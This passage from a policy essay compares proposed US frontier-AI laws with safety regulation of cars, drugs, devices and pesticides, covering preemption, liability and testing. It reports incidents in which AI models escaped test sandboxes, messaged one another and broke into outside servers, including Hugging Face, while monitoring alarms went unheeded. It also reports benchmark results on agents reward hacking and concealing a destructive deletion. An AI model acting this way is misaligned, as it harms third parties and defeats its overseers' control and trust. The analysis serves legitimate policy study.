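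Government examiners would check whether a developer follows its framework and whether the framework meets the standards. ARI compares these examiners to the Federal Reserve staff who continuously supervise the largest banks. Private IVOs could later take over some of the checks on whether developers follow their frameworks, but never the assessment of the frameworks themselves. Developers would pay the IVOs through a fund run by the regulator, and no IVO could get more than a set share of its revenue from one developer. Eventually each developer would have two IVOs for each kind of risk, one chosen by the developer and one assigned by the government. A marked difference between their findings would prompt a review, which is a sensible way to catch a lenient IVO. The system would expire after nine years unless Congress renewed it.

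Anthropic had been privately circulating its own draft bill in Congress before Politico published it in October. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* reports that safety advocates considered the draft weaker than the FRONTIER Act. Under the draft, outside evaluators wouldn't need a license, and the government could block a model only by persuading a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk.

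The proposals therefore differ on who has to wait when officials see an emergency. Anthropic's draft requires the government to win in court before it can stop the model. The FRONTIER Act lets the government stop it first, and the developer may wait weeks for a judge. Under ARI's blueprint, an order would take effect at once but lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. ARI's version seems the best compromise, because some dangers can't wait for a hearing and the Fable episode showed that an order with no published reasons can harm a company.

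Other legislators would rely more on liability for harm after a model is in use. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* reports that a House Democrat floated a draft in October to make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue its developers. On the same day, the top Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee released a framework on catastrophic risk. One Senate draft is based on a duty of care, a legal obligation to take reasonable precautions. In an ordinary negligence case, a court may ask whether a precaution would have cost less than the harm it was likely to prevent. By that standard, Calder would have to spend the $50 million it could save under the FRONTIER Act's test. But a developer would have to guess what a court would later call reasonable.

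The AI Kill Switch Act deals with shutting down a model. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) lists mandatory kill switches among the ideas attracting support from both parties. A switch would make a recall faster, but officials would still need a standard for deciding when to use it. It would also do little about copies that people had already downloaded to run on their own computers.

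| Law or proposal | Main requirement | Closest existing method | Important difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, New York and Illinois laws | Publish and follow a framework; Illinois adds an outside audit | Self-certification, as for cars | The company writes its own standard |
| FRONTIER Act (July version) | Federal minimum requirements for frameworks; IVO review of the largest developers | Laboratory certification, with emergency recall | A developer can fail the review and keep selling |
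| SAFE AI Act outline | Federal safety requirements and outside checks | Between vehicle standards and laboratory certification | The sponsors haven't yet published the bill's text |
| ARI blueprint | Government standards and government examiners | Vehicle standards | Examiners check every developer from the start, and standards can't be weakened |
| Anthropic's draft | Evaluation by outsiders | Laboratory certification | Nobody licenses the evaluators |
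| Senate duty-of-care draft | Reasonable precautions | Lawsuits after an injury | A catastrophe could exceed any damages a company could pay |
| AI Kill Switch Act | A way to shut a model down | Recall | It deals with stopping a model, not with making it safer to use |
| American AI Security Act | NSA review before release | Drug approval | A developer can release the model if the NSA misses its deadline |

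Gottheimer's bill, the American AI Security Act, is the only proposal that closely resembles drug approval. Examinations under the FRONTIER Act and the ARI blueprint would cover a developer's safety practices as a whole, and the developer could release a new model between examinations. None of the proposals sets a numerical limit like the 300 g limit for bicycle helmets, and each leaves the hardest technical decision to an agency, an IVO or a court.

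### Before the new Congress

Obernolte said in September that he hoped for a committee hearing on the FRONTIER Act in November and a floor vote on a combined AI bill in December, according to Saxena. The bill was then still with two House committees, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). Sponsors will have to reintroduce any bill that doesn't pass before this Congress ends on January 3, 2027.

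By then Democrats will control both chambers. Lau and colleagues count at least 259 Democrats to 173 Republicans in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate. An exit poll cited by Crowell & Moring found that AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor for 56% of voters, though many of those voters may have been thinking more about electricity bills than about AI escaping human control. More than two dozen House members from both parties have formed a caucus on AI safety, which Beyer co-chairs. Incoming committee leaders are already resisting a proposed select panel on AI because it would take over some of their work.

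Trump can still veto any bill that passes, and in March the White House asked for a "minimally burdensome national standard". Senate Democrats would need at least four Republican votes to end a filibuster. If every member voted, overriding a veto would take 11 Republicans in the Senate and about 31 in the House, so Trahan could lose more than one vote by losing Obernolte's support.

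## Stricter state laws and lawsuits above a federal floor

A federal safety floor sets a minimum for manufacturers, but it often also prevents state legislatures from setting stricter rules. Congress can displace only weaker state rules, which lawyers call floor preemption, or displace stricter ones as well, which they call ceiling preemption. States also make safety law through their courts. For cars and many household goods, Congress has barred states from writing stricter standards but still lets state juries hold a company liable when it has met the federal standard.

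### Cars

Under section 30103 of the vehicle statute, once a federal safety standard is in effect, a state may set its own standard for "the same aspect of performance" only if it is identical to the federal one. California therefore can't lower the limit on the head injury score from 700 to 500, except for cars the state buys for its own use. But states can still regulate aspects of performance that no federal standard covers. They can write rules for driverless cars partly because no federal standard measures how well a car drives.

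The same section preserves common-law liability for manufacturers that comply with the federal standard. Together, the two clauses seem to prevent a state legislature from requiring a safer car but allow a jury to hold a manufacturer liable for not building one, though the Supreme Court has found the division less simple.

In 1992 Alexis Geier, wearing her seat belt, drove a 1987 Honda Accord into a tree and was badly hurt. She sued Honda for not installing an airbag. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), five justices ruled against her. They agreed with her that the federal ban on differing state standards didn't cover her lawsuit, since Congress had expected some suits to survive. But they held that a suit couldn't go ahead if it would defeat the federal standard's purpose. The 1984 version of Standard 208 at first required passive restraints in only 10% of new cars and let makers choose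 between airbags and automatic belts. The Department of Transportation had wanted a mix so that it could compare the devices while costs fell and the public got used to them. A jury verdict requiring an airbag in every 1987 Accord would have undone that plan. The four dissenters objected that the majority had found the conflict in the department's explanations of the rule rather than in the rule itself.

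*Williamson v. Mazda* (2011) looked similar but had the opposite result. Thanh Williamson died in a head-on collision while wearing a lap belt in the rear aisle seat of a Mazda minivan. Two family members wearing lap-and-shoulder belts survived. Federal rules had let Mazda install either kind of belt in that seat. The department had allowed the choice mainly because shoulder belts there would have cost too much for the lives they saved, and it had no particular wish for a variety of belts. The Court unanimously let the suit proceed, reasoning that if a judgment about cost were enough to block lawsuits, nearly every federal minimum would become a maximum.

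An agency's reasons for giving manufacturers a choice of safeguards can determine whether injured people may sue. If an agency ever gives AI developers such a choice, it should explain why, because a court may read that explanation years later.

Congress wrote similar clauses for household products. A CPSC standard displaces any different state or local standard for the same risk, unless the Commission grants an exemption. New York City has required e-bikes to be certified since 2023, and if the Commission adopts its pending battery rule, that rule might displace part of the city's law.

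### Drugs, devices and weedkiller

Congress never wrote a general clause displacing state law for prescription drugs. Courts instead ask whether a company could obey both federal and state law, and whether the state law would frustrate Congress's purpose.

Diana Levine, a Vermont musician, lost her forearm after a clinic injected her with Phenergan, an anti-nausea drug, and some of it got into an artery. The label warned of this danger, but a jury found the warning inadequate. The maker, Wyeth, argued that it couldn't change a label the FDA had approved. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court rejected this argument 6–3. FDA rules let a brand-name company strengthen a warning at once and seek approval afterwards, and Wyeth had no clear evidence that the agency would have refused to allow a stronger one. The Court also noted that the FDA had limited resources to monitor 11,000 drugs,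 and that lawsuits can uncover risks the agency has missed.

*PLIVA v. Mensing*, decided two years later, concerned two women who developed a severe movement disorder after taking generic metoclopramide, a stomach drug, for years. A generic drug's label must match the brand-name label, so its maker can't strengthen a warning independently. Five justices held that federal law therefore barred the women's claims. A patient's right to sue over a warning can thus depend on whether the pharmacist dispenses the brand-name drug or the generic. Justice Thomas, who wrote the decision, conceded that from the women's perspective this "makes little sense". In 2013 the FDA proposed letting generic makers update their labels on their own, but it withdrew the proposal in 2018.

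The device law does have a preemption clause, which bars state "requirements" that differ from or add to federal ones. *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008) concerned a balloon catheter that burst in Charles Riegel's artery after his doctor inflated it beyond the pressure stated on the label. Eight justices held that Riegel and his wife couldn't sue over the design or the label. The FDA had approved that particular catheter after a detailed review, and Medtronic couldn't change it without permission, so a verdict that it should have been safer would have added a state requirement. Justice Scalia argued that juries see the patient a device injured but not the patients it helped. That worry is fair, but the approval process also misses problems, and when it does, the ruling leaves many patients without compensation.

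Patients can still sue a company that broke FDA requirements. They can also usually sue over devices that reached the market by clearance, because the FDA mostly compares those with older devices instead of judging their safety from scratch. DePuy's metal hip was cleared this way, and DePuy's owner, Johnson & Johnson, agreed in 2013 to pay about $2.5 billion to settle thousands of claims. If the hip had gone through full approval, many of those patients might have had no case.

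In June 2026 the Court applied similar reasoning to pesticides. John Durnell blamed Monsanto's Roundup weedkiller for his cancer, and a Missouri jury found that the company should have warned him. The state appeals court upheld the verdict, but the Supreme Court reversed it by 7 to 2 (Holland & Knight, 2026). The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved a label with no cancer warning. According to Morgan Lewis' *US Supreme Court Holds FIFRA Preempts State Law Failure to Warn Claims* (2026), the main issue was whether that approval counted as a federal "requirement". The Court held that it did, so state law couldn't demand a different label.

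The law firm Dechert expects the reasoning in *Monsanto v. Durnell* to reach other products whose statutes have similar clauses, including over-the-counter drugs, cosmetics and some foods. (Congress separately preserved product-liability suits over the first two, so the ruling may matter more there for suits over misleading labels.)

| Product | Can a state set a stricter rule? | Can an injured person sue? |
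|---|---|---|
| Cars | Not where a federal standard covers the same aspect of performance | Usually, unless the suit would defeat a deliberate federal choice (*Geier*, *Williamson*) |
| Brand-name prescription drugs | No general ban, but courts block rules that conflict with federal law | Usually (*Wyeth*) |
| Generic drugs | Same as for brand-name drugs | Usually not over warnings (*PLIVA*) |
| Devices with premarket approval | Not without an FDA exemption | Only if the maker broke a federal requirement (*Riegel*) |
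| Cleared devices | Often, unless the FDA has set a specific requirement for that device | Usually |
| Pesticides | A state can restrict sale and use, but can't require a different label | Not over a missing warning that the EPA didn't require (*Durnell*) |
| Household goods with a CPSC standard | Not without a CPSC exemption | Usually |
| Household goods with no federal standard | Yes | Usually |

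Medical device makers are hardest to sue over the devices that the FDA reviews most closely. That makes some sense if the review is good, but prescription drugs get an equally demanding review and brand-name drug companies can still be sued. The wording of the statute therefore matters at least as much as the quality of the review.

### The campaign against state AI laws

The federal government began trying to displace state AI laws before it had many rules to replace them. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on those laws from a budget bill. President Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on December 11, 2025. *Trump and GOP Lawmakers Push for New National AI Legislation* (Lennett, 2026) describes the order's main instructions. The Justice Department would form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department would list the "onerous"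 ones. States with such laws would lose access to some federal broadband money.

An executive order can't repeal a state law. The president can tell federal lawyers to argue that a state law conflicts with the Constitution or an existing federal statute, but a judge has to agree. Alan Butler, who runs the Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), has made this argument against each of the administration's moves, including a policy statement the Federal Trade Commission proposed in July, which treats laws like Colorado's AI Act as "impliedly preempted" where they conflict with a federal regulatory scheme.

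Pressure may weaken or stop state laws even without a court ruling. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) reports that Colorado replaced its 2024 AI Act in May with a weaker law based on giving notice, before any court had ruled on suits by xAI and the Justice Department. In February the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a frontier AI bill there. The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). Its Republican author, Doug Fiefia, later defeated a sitting state senator in the June primary.

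In its March 2026 legislative framework, the White House asked Congress to override state AI laws that "impose undue burdens". It also opposed creating a new federal body to write rules for AI in general, favoring existing regulators and industry-led standards. No existing agency regulates frontier models as such, so this approach could limit state laws on them without setting a federal floor.

### Which state laws the AI bills would displace

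The FRONTIER Act as introduced in July 2026 is narrower. Section 9 would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for incident reporting, outside auditing and verification, and transparency about catastrophic risk. According to a summary from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, states would keep their generally applicable laws, their rules for those who deploy or use AI, their protections for minors, and control over their own purchases.

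Fiefia's bill in Utah would have required large developers to publish a safety plan and report incidents within 15 days. Section 9 would probably block both duties. The child protection plans that the bill required for popular chatbots would probably survive. Its right for whistleblowers to sue might also survive, since protecting employees isn't one of the three areas.

Read literally, the word "new" might exempt California's SB 53, which is already in force, but Trahan's summary lists SB 53 among the laws the clause is aimed at. Congress should probably resolve this ambiguity before a court has to.

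More importantly, the July bill would bar states from regulating whole areas, even on points that the federal rules don't address, while the vehicle statute lets states act where the federal standards have gaps. For example, under the bill a state probably couldn't require frameworks to cover containment during testing, which the bill leaves out.

The June draft drew the line differently. It would have blocked state laws that specifically regulate the *development* of AI models, but only for three years. The Future of Privacy Forum points out that development is hard to separate from deployment, since a law about how companies offer chatbots may force them to change how they train or test the model. Fiefia and 202 other state lawmakers signed a letter against the three-year freeze, and he was still attacking the idea in December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI," as Keith reported.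 Trahan's summary of the July bill gives no end date.

The case for a single national rule is that a developer trains one model for the whole country, so one strict state can in effect regulate everyone. Matt Schruers, head of the Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), also warns that state laws can contradict each other. Some require websites to verify users' ages, while others restrict the personal information companies would need to do so.

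CCIA's economist estimated that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, but about $561 billion of that is extra tax revenue from an assumed increase in AI use, according to Broadband Breakfast. The same analysis counted 131 state AI laws enacted in 2025. Very few of them concern frontier models, and the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois closely resemble one another. The industry's concern for small businesses is also weaker for frontier laws, because a small business can't afford to train a model with 10^26 operations. So there is a reasonable case for uniform AI rules in general, but the patchwork of state laws seems worse in other areas than in frontier safety.

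Trahan's November revision of the FRONTIER Act, ARI's blueprint and the SAFE AI Act would also leave stricter state laws in place. Representative Sara Jacobs calls the SAFE AI Act "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's announcement. Her Republican co-sponsor, Celeste Maloy, wants Utah to be able to set its own safeguards.

### Who decides what counts as stricter

Under a federal floor, someone has to compare state and federal law, which can be difficult even for a simple rule like a deadline. Suppose Congress required developers to report every critical safety incident within 72 hours. California normally allows 15 days but requires a report within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger of death or serious injury. California's law would be weaker than the federal one for most incidents and stricter for the worst ones. A judge who compared the laws as a whole might throw out the 24-hour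 rule along with the rest, while one who compared them provision by provision would keep it.

Comparing the laws provision by provision seems better, since a developer facing two deadlines can obey both laws by meeting the earlier one. But some laws conflict even when both are meant to protect people. One state might require developers to publish details of their safeguards so that the public can judge them, and another might require developers to keep those details secret so that attackers can't study them.

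Congress has tried letting an agency decide whether a state can set a stricter standard. The CPSC can exempt a state standard that provides "a significantly higher degree of protection" and doesn't unduly burden interstate commerce. For vehicle emissions, California can ask the EPA for a waiver if the state has determined that its standards, taken together, are at least as protective as the federal ones. These waivers have become political. The EPA withdrew part of one in 2019 and restored it in 2022, and Congress canceled three others in 2025.

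If a federal official had to approve each stricter AI law, an administration that dislikes state AI laws could turn the floor into a ceiling by refusing. Courts would be more independent, but they take years and may disagree with one another, as they did over Roundup. Perhaps the safest rule is to let a state law stand until a court finds that it is weaker than the federal one or that a company can't obey both. Butler similarly wants Congress to match the strongest state protections and leave real conflicts to the courts.

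### Is an AI model a product?

Even where a state can't set its own standard, lawsuits may push a company to do more than the federal minimum. That pressure depends partly on whether the law treats an AI model as a product. People hurt by a defective product can often win without proving that the maker was careless, while people harmed by a service or bad advice usually must prove carelessness.

Courts developed product liability for physical goods. In a 1991 case, *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons*, two people had relied on an encyclopedia of mushrooms, eaten poisonous ones and needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court held that the ideas in a book aren't a product. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court distinguished the charts from the book by comparing them to a compass. It also suggested that software might be a product. A chatbot that gives bad advice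 resembles both the book and the compass in some ways.

The best-known ruling on chatbots came from a lawsuit against Character.AI, an app where people talk to invented characters. Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide in 2024 after months of intense conversations with one of the characters. His mother, Megan Garcia, sued the company, its founders and Google. In May 2025 Judge Anne Conway let most of the claims proceed. She treated the app as a product for claims about its design, such as its lack of age checks, but not for claims about the ideas expressed in the conversations. She also declined, at that stage, to hold that the chatbot's output was protected speech.

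The ruling matters to model developers because Conway let Garcia pursue Google as the alleged supplier of a component. But it was a preliminary decision by one trial judge, which other courts don't have to follow. In January 2026 the companies agreed to settle with Garcia and several other families, so no jury or appeals court decided the question in her case. The lawsuits probably contributed to Character.AI's decision in late 2025 to stop letting minors hold open-ended conversations with its characters, though legislators were also pressing the company.

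Congress could settle the matter by statute. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September 2025, would define AI systems as products and let people sue developers in federal court over defective designs and inadequate warnings. It would also let states provide stronger protection.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, has written a detailed model bill for states, the *Frontier AI Product Liability Act*. It would treat a frontier model as a product and its developer as the manufacturer. A developer couldn't defend itself by arguing that the model had acted autonomously or unexpectedly. If another company had altered the model, the developer could avoid liability only by proving that the change was substantial, that the developer couldn't reasonably have foreseen its effect, and that it caused the harm. Ordinary fine-tuning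 wouldn't count as a substantial change.

Courts would decide whether a model was defective by looking at whether a person could realistically have intervened in time, how well the developer had protected the model against misuse and theft, and how it had tested the model before release. Developers would have to keep records on all three for at least six years. If the records were missing, the court could assume that they would have hurt the developer's case. This is sensible, since the developer holds nearly all the evidence.

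The bill defines a frontier model much less carefully. It would cover any model that can work in two areas, such as language and planning, and could cause death or "severe psychological harm" without meaningful human control. That might include a companion chatbot trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations.

As in the vehicle statute, complying with government rules wouldn't by itself defeat a claim. It is uncertain whether the FRONTIER Act would preempt such a law. Ordinary product liability is a generally applicable law, so Section 9 should preserve it, but a statute written only for frontier AI may not qualify. After *Geier*, even a clause that preserves lawsuits may not protect a lawsuit that conflicts with a federal purpose. A developer whose IVO had approved its safeguards might argue that Congress wanted licensed experts, not juries, to decide what was adequate. *Williamson* answers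 that argument, provided that Congress or the Commerce Department makes clear that the IVO's test is only a minimum.

### Harm larger than the company

Lawsuits work best against harms that happen fairly often, have a traceable cause and cost less than the company can pay. Catastrophes cost more than the company can pay, and they may also be rare or hard to trace. A company that can't pay for all the harm it might cause has too little reason to prevent it, which the economist Steven Shavell called the judgment-proof problem in 1986.

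Calder, the imaginary developer, could prevent $5 billion in expected losses by halving its 1% chance of causing a $1 trillion disaster. But if Calder has only $20 billion to lose, halving the chance saves the company 0.5% of $20 billion, or $100 million. It would pay for a $50 million precaution but refuse a $200 million one, even though the second would also prevent far more in expected losses than it costs. If Calder's lawyers thought victims had only a 50% chance of proving that the model was to blame, the most it would spend would fall to $50 million.

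The model bill would help a little by making developers, distributors and deployers jointly liable, so that victims could collect from the richest company involved. Liability should also deter Google more than a startup, because Google has more to lose. Neither would help much if a disaster ruined everyone involved or stopped the courts from working.

Gabriel Weil, a law professor, proposed a way around this in 2024. When an AI system causes a smaller accident that could easily have been a catastrophe, a court would add punitive damages for the larger risk the developer had taken. The developer would then pay for that risk while it was still solvent. This works only if a smaller accident happens first and juries can estimate the larger risk. The Supreme Court has held that punitive damages of more than nine times the compensation will rarely be constitutional. After a $10 million accident,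 Calder would normally owe at most $90 million in punitive damages, though the expected loss from the risk it had taken was $10 billion.

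## How a frontier model differs from a drug, a car or an appliance

The FDA can regulate drugs one at a time because each drug is a specific molecule, a known company sponsors it, and that company would struggle to test or sell it in secret. Carpenter and Ezell set out these conditions and asked in 2024 whether frontier AI meets them. Some of the conditions depend on institutions outside the FDA. For example, insurers mostly pay only for drugs on their lists, so a drug sold in secret would make little money.

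They found a poor fit but didn't call it permanent, since drug approval itself took most of a century to develop. The events of 2026 have shown that frontier developers are easy to identify. It is harder to say what the product is, when it becomes dangerous, how to keep a foreign one out, and whom the law should protect.

### Few firms and large data centers

Training a frontier model takes so much computing power that a company could hardly do it unnoticed. If each chip performs 400 trillion useful operations a second, a training run of 10^26 operations would need about 32,000 chips for three months, plus a building and electricity to run them. Carpenter and Ezell suggest that companies renting out computing power could detect such a run even if the developer didn't report it. The expense of training also keeps the number of developers small. ARI intends its blueprint to cover only a "handful"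 of them, far fewer than the firms that supply e-bikes.

Two of the conditions for drug-style approval, identifiable firms and observable development, therefore look fairly secure for now, but they may not last as algorithms improve. ARI calls computation an imperfect proxy and eventually wants a definition based on what models can do. *Certified Safe* (2024), a detailed proposal for approving frontier models, also lists among its main challenges that a computation threshold may be inadequate. Nor can a regulator tell what a model is doing by observing the data center it runs in.

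### When a model becomes a new product

A tablet of the leukemia drug imatinib contains the same molecule today as in 2001, so doctors can pool evidence from thousands of patients. A model can change from month to month, because its developer may retrain it and another company may fine-tune it (train it further on a small set of examples) or connect it to tools such as a web browser. Carpenter and Ezell point out that these changes can alter a model's risk, so evidence about one version may not apply to the next. A company that builds on someone else's model may also know too little about it to test the result properly.

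Tracking computing power doesn't help much in detecting fine-tuning. Fine-tuning a model with 10^21 operations would take about 30 of the same chips for a day, too little for anyone to notice.

Legislators therefore have to say which changes turn a model into a new product. The FRONTIER Act, as introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives, calls such a change a "substantial modification" and defines it as "a significant change in how such model is deployed" that makes an assessment of catastrophic risk necessary. The bill's examples are letting customers fine-tune the model, releasing its weights, and adding a feature.

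The bill's definition of a substantial change is nearly circular. A developer must report on the risks of a modified model if the change is substantial, but the change is substantial only if it calls for a risk assessment. The definition also refers to deployment, so it may not cover a developer that retrains a model to be much better at hacking but offers it to customers in the same way. The retrained model might count as "new", but the bill doesn't define that word. The Under Secretary would have to write clearer criteria.

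The bill is also unclear about changes that other companies make, since later modifications count toward the threshold of 10^26 operations. Suppose a startup downloads a model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations and adds 10^21 of its own, or one part in 200,000. The bill could mean that the startup has trained a frontier model and must publish a report on it, or that only the original developer has trained one.

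For most developers, a substantial modification would require little more than publishing a new report. But unless the secretary of commerce decided otherwise, an emergency order against one model would also cover versions that the developer had fine-tuned, compressed or merged with another model, and later models trained largely on the original model's output.

The FDA's change control plans deal with a milder version of this problem in medical software, but they depend on a specific intended use, which a general-purpose model doesn't have. It seems more promising to examine the developer as well as its models, as the FRONTIER Act's IVOs and ARI's government examiners would. If the developer has good ways of deciding when to retest, the regulator doesn't have to study every version.

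Safety floors that depend on one fixed version, such as electrical certification and model-by-model approval, work least well for a product that keeps changing. If each NSA review under the American AI Security Act took 30 days and a developer made a substantial change every two months, the developer would have a version under review half the time. It could presumably keep selling the old version while it waited, but that would be a bad result if the change fixed a safety flaw.

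### Harm before release

Carpenter and Ezell note that a failed drug sits on a shelf, and nobody is likely to steal it and use it for something else. Drugs can injure people in trials, but those people have agreed to take part. In 2026, AI developers disclosed that models had broken into the systems of outsiders who had not consented, in several cases before the models' release.

The most serious case began during training. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), in May models found ways to reach the internet and leave messages for one another, neither of which OpenAI had allowed. In July, OpenAI gave several models a hacking test with reduced safeguards, and agents that got stuck broke into Hugging Face to look for the answers.

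Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that they ran their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production servers and downloaded four private code repositories. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems and read 956 stored secrets. OpenAI had missed several chances to stop them. One of its teams saw forbidden internet access in May, and a monitoring tool raised an alarm on June 27, but on-call staff decided the evaluation could continue.

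The model chiefly responsible was a research prototype that, according to OpenAI (2026), was "never intended for public release", so OpenAI would never have applied for permission to sell it. GPT-5.6 Sol, which the Trump administration had just cleared for a broad launch, also took part. That clearance concerned what customers could do with the model and didn't stop OpenAI from running it internally with fewer safeguards.

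In September, Anthropic described four smaller incidents. Its models were doing hacking exercises and had been told they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left them online. One model attacked a real company that shared a name with the fictional target, copied user data in bulk and deleted records. Another, Mythos 5, published a malicious software package that 15 outside systems installed, then used credentials from one of those systems to enter a security company's database. Anthropic concluded that its models tended to disregard evidence that their surroundings were real. Its audits before release had not revealed misalignment this severe.

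Government testing carries the same danger. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test by the UK AI Security Institute, which had deliberately given the model access. An agency that required more testing before release could therefore cause some of the harm it was trying to prevent.

Drug law offers a precedent for regulating a product before its release, because the FDA's authority starts before human trials. *Certified Safe* proposes something similar for AI, based mainly on how the Federal Aviation Administration certifies types of aircraft. Before starting a very large training run, a company would have to get the regulator's permission, agree on security measures and estimate how the model's abilities would develop. During training, the company and the regulator would settle what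 the company had to demonstrate before release. *Certified Safe* concedes that a company could evade these requirements by quietly using a model internally.

Some of the 2026 proposals also cover what happens inside a company. ARI counts internal use as deployment, and the FRONTIER Act's emergency orders could suspend a model's development or internal use. But the AI Kill Switch Act might not have covered the Hugging Face breach, even though its sponsors cited the breach when they announced the bill. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill applies to systems offered to others, and to incidents "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing". The timing probably explains the gap, since the draft is dated July 13, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the breach (Virtualization & Cloud Review, 2026).

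Anthropic believes that its incidents wouldn't have happened if the test environments had been offline as planned. A simple design standard could require developers to disconnect test computers from the internet and confirm that they are offline before starting. But OpenAI's models found a way out even though they had no direct internet access. For models that capable, an inspector would have to test whether the barrier withstands a determined attack.

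A safety floor that begins at release can't prevent this kind of harm, whether the floor is premarket approval, a maker's certification or a laboratory's mark. Approval could still work if developers needed it before training or dangerous testing, but officials would then have to judge a model that doesn't exist yet.

### Published weights and foreign models

A customs officer can stop a hair dryer that lacks a protective plug, but once a developer publishes a model's weights, people can copy the file across any border. In November 2026 the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, large and small, were adopting Chinese models with downloadable weights. OpenAI expects open models to soon match the abilities of the models behind the Hugging Face breach.

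Once a developer has released a model for download, a recall is nearly useless, because the developer can remove the file from its own website but not from other people's computers. An emergency order under the FRONTIER Act would bind the developer, its affiliates and anyone who knowingly acted with them, but probably not someone unconnected to them who had already downloaded the model.

For American developers, this strengthens the argument for approval before release, because a regulator can't correct a mistake afterwards. But Congress has little power over a Chinese developer with no staff or property in the United States. Carpenter and Ezell add that looser rules elsewhere could attract laboratories and data centers, and that thieves might steal a developer's private weights.

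Computing power is only a partial answer, because American officials may be able to watch American data centers but have much less access to Chinese ones. Carpenter and Ezell find some encouragement in the history of drug regulation. European regulators long demanded less evidence than the FDA, but they gradually moved toward the American standard instead of lowering it. That may be harder to repeat with AI, since a developer that gives its model away loses little if the United States shuts it out.

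A more practical approach is to regulate the businesses that use the models, much as OSHA requires employers to use certified equipment. Congress could require American companies to use only certified models and cloud providers to host only those. Foreign developers who wanted American business users would then have a reason to seek certification. The rule would not stop a criminal from running a copy of an uncertified model on private computers.

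Recalls do not work once a model's weights have been published. If a foreign developer published them, approval and self-certification also fail where they depend on that developer's cooperation. Third-party certification works best, provided that the law puts the duty on the user.

### Outsiders and hostile users

A helmet protects its wearer, and a drug's benefits and side effects mostly fall on the same patient. Product law also protects some other people, such as pedestrians who could be hit by a car with bad brakes and neighbors who could die in an e-bike battery fire. But frontier AI laws are mainly about harm to people other than the user. California's SB 53, which Counsel Stack reproduces, covers risks such as a model carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight or escaping its developer's control, and contains much less about ordinary injuries to the person using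 the model.

This makes it harder to weigh benefits against risks. OpenAI's test put Hugging Face at risk and gave it nothing in return. But under the FRONTIER Act's standard for IVOs, large gains for users could outweigh a danger to people who never agreed to it.

Private certification is also likely to spread more slowly for AI models than for electrical devices, unless insurers or the law requires it. People like to see a UL mark on a lamp partly because they don't want their own homes to burn down. A business choosing an AI model has less reason to pay extra for safeguards that mostly protect strangers.

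Some users also intend the harm. Smith (2025) reported that Anthropic had stopped what it called the first documented large-scale cyberattack run mostly by AI. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers malicious activity that the company disrupted from December 2025 to August 2026 in seven areas, including surveillance, fraud and biological misuse. A developer can't stop these users with warnings or instructions, which product safety relies on heavily.

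Hostile users also make a fixed test less reliable. A helmet design that passes an impact test will pass again a month later, because the anvil is the same. But people who attack a model's safeguards keep trying new methods and share the ones that work, so a model may pass one month and fail the next even if its developer hasn't changed it.

Vehicle regulators have faced this problem on a small scale. A federal standard requires a car's starting system to prevent the engine from starting normally without the key, partly because thieves crash stolen cars. In 2022 a method of stealing certain Kias and Hyundais spread on social media, and by February 2023 NHTSA had linked it to at least 14 crashes and eight deaths. The agency declined to order a recall, explaining that the standard didn't address criminals breaking open the steering column. The carmakers offered a free software update, but owners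 had to get it installed.

An AI developer can react faster if its model runs on its own servers, because it can watch for attacks, block a new method for every customer at once and close the accounts of people who keep trying. A useful floor for misuse might therefore require a minimum score before release and set a deadline for fixing a serious bypass once the developer learns of it. Without that deadline, self-certification against a fixed test would be too weak, and so would approval before release, since officials can only judge a model against the attacks they already know about. The deadline would do little for a model with published weights, because users could keep running the old version or remove the safeguards.

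## Whether AI tests can support a minimum standard

A safety test can serve as a legal minimum only if it measures a definite quantity, gives the same result whoever runs it, has a pass-fail threshold, and predicts real harm. The head injury limit for cars meets all four requirements, if imperfectly. By late 2026, AI testers had many quantities to measure, but few agreed thresholds and little evidence about how scores relate to harm.

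### Tests of cheating, hacking and laboratory skill

On December 1, 2026, the security startup Gray Swan launched a public tracker of AI hazards. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking, in which an AI agent satisfies the scoring system without doing the job properly. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that each model faces 25 scenarios in 11 environments, and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. In one example, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using, and didn't report it.

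OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of scenarios, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 in 4.1% and Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash in 62.8%. The gap between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be due to chance. But the error range for Opus 5.5 is 1.2% to 7.8%, so if the law set a limit of 5%, nobody could say with confidence whether that model complied.

Gray Swan sets no pass mark. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* quotes Gray Swan's view that "the rate to aim for is very close to 0%", because agents get many chances to cheat in a day's work. Even at a cheating rate of 0.8%, an agent with 100 independent chances has a 55% probability of cheating at least once.

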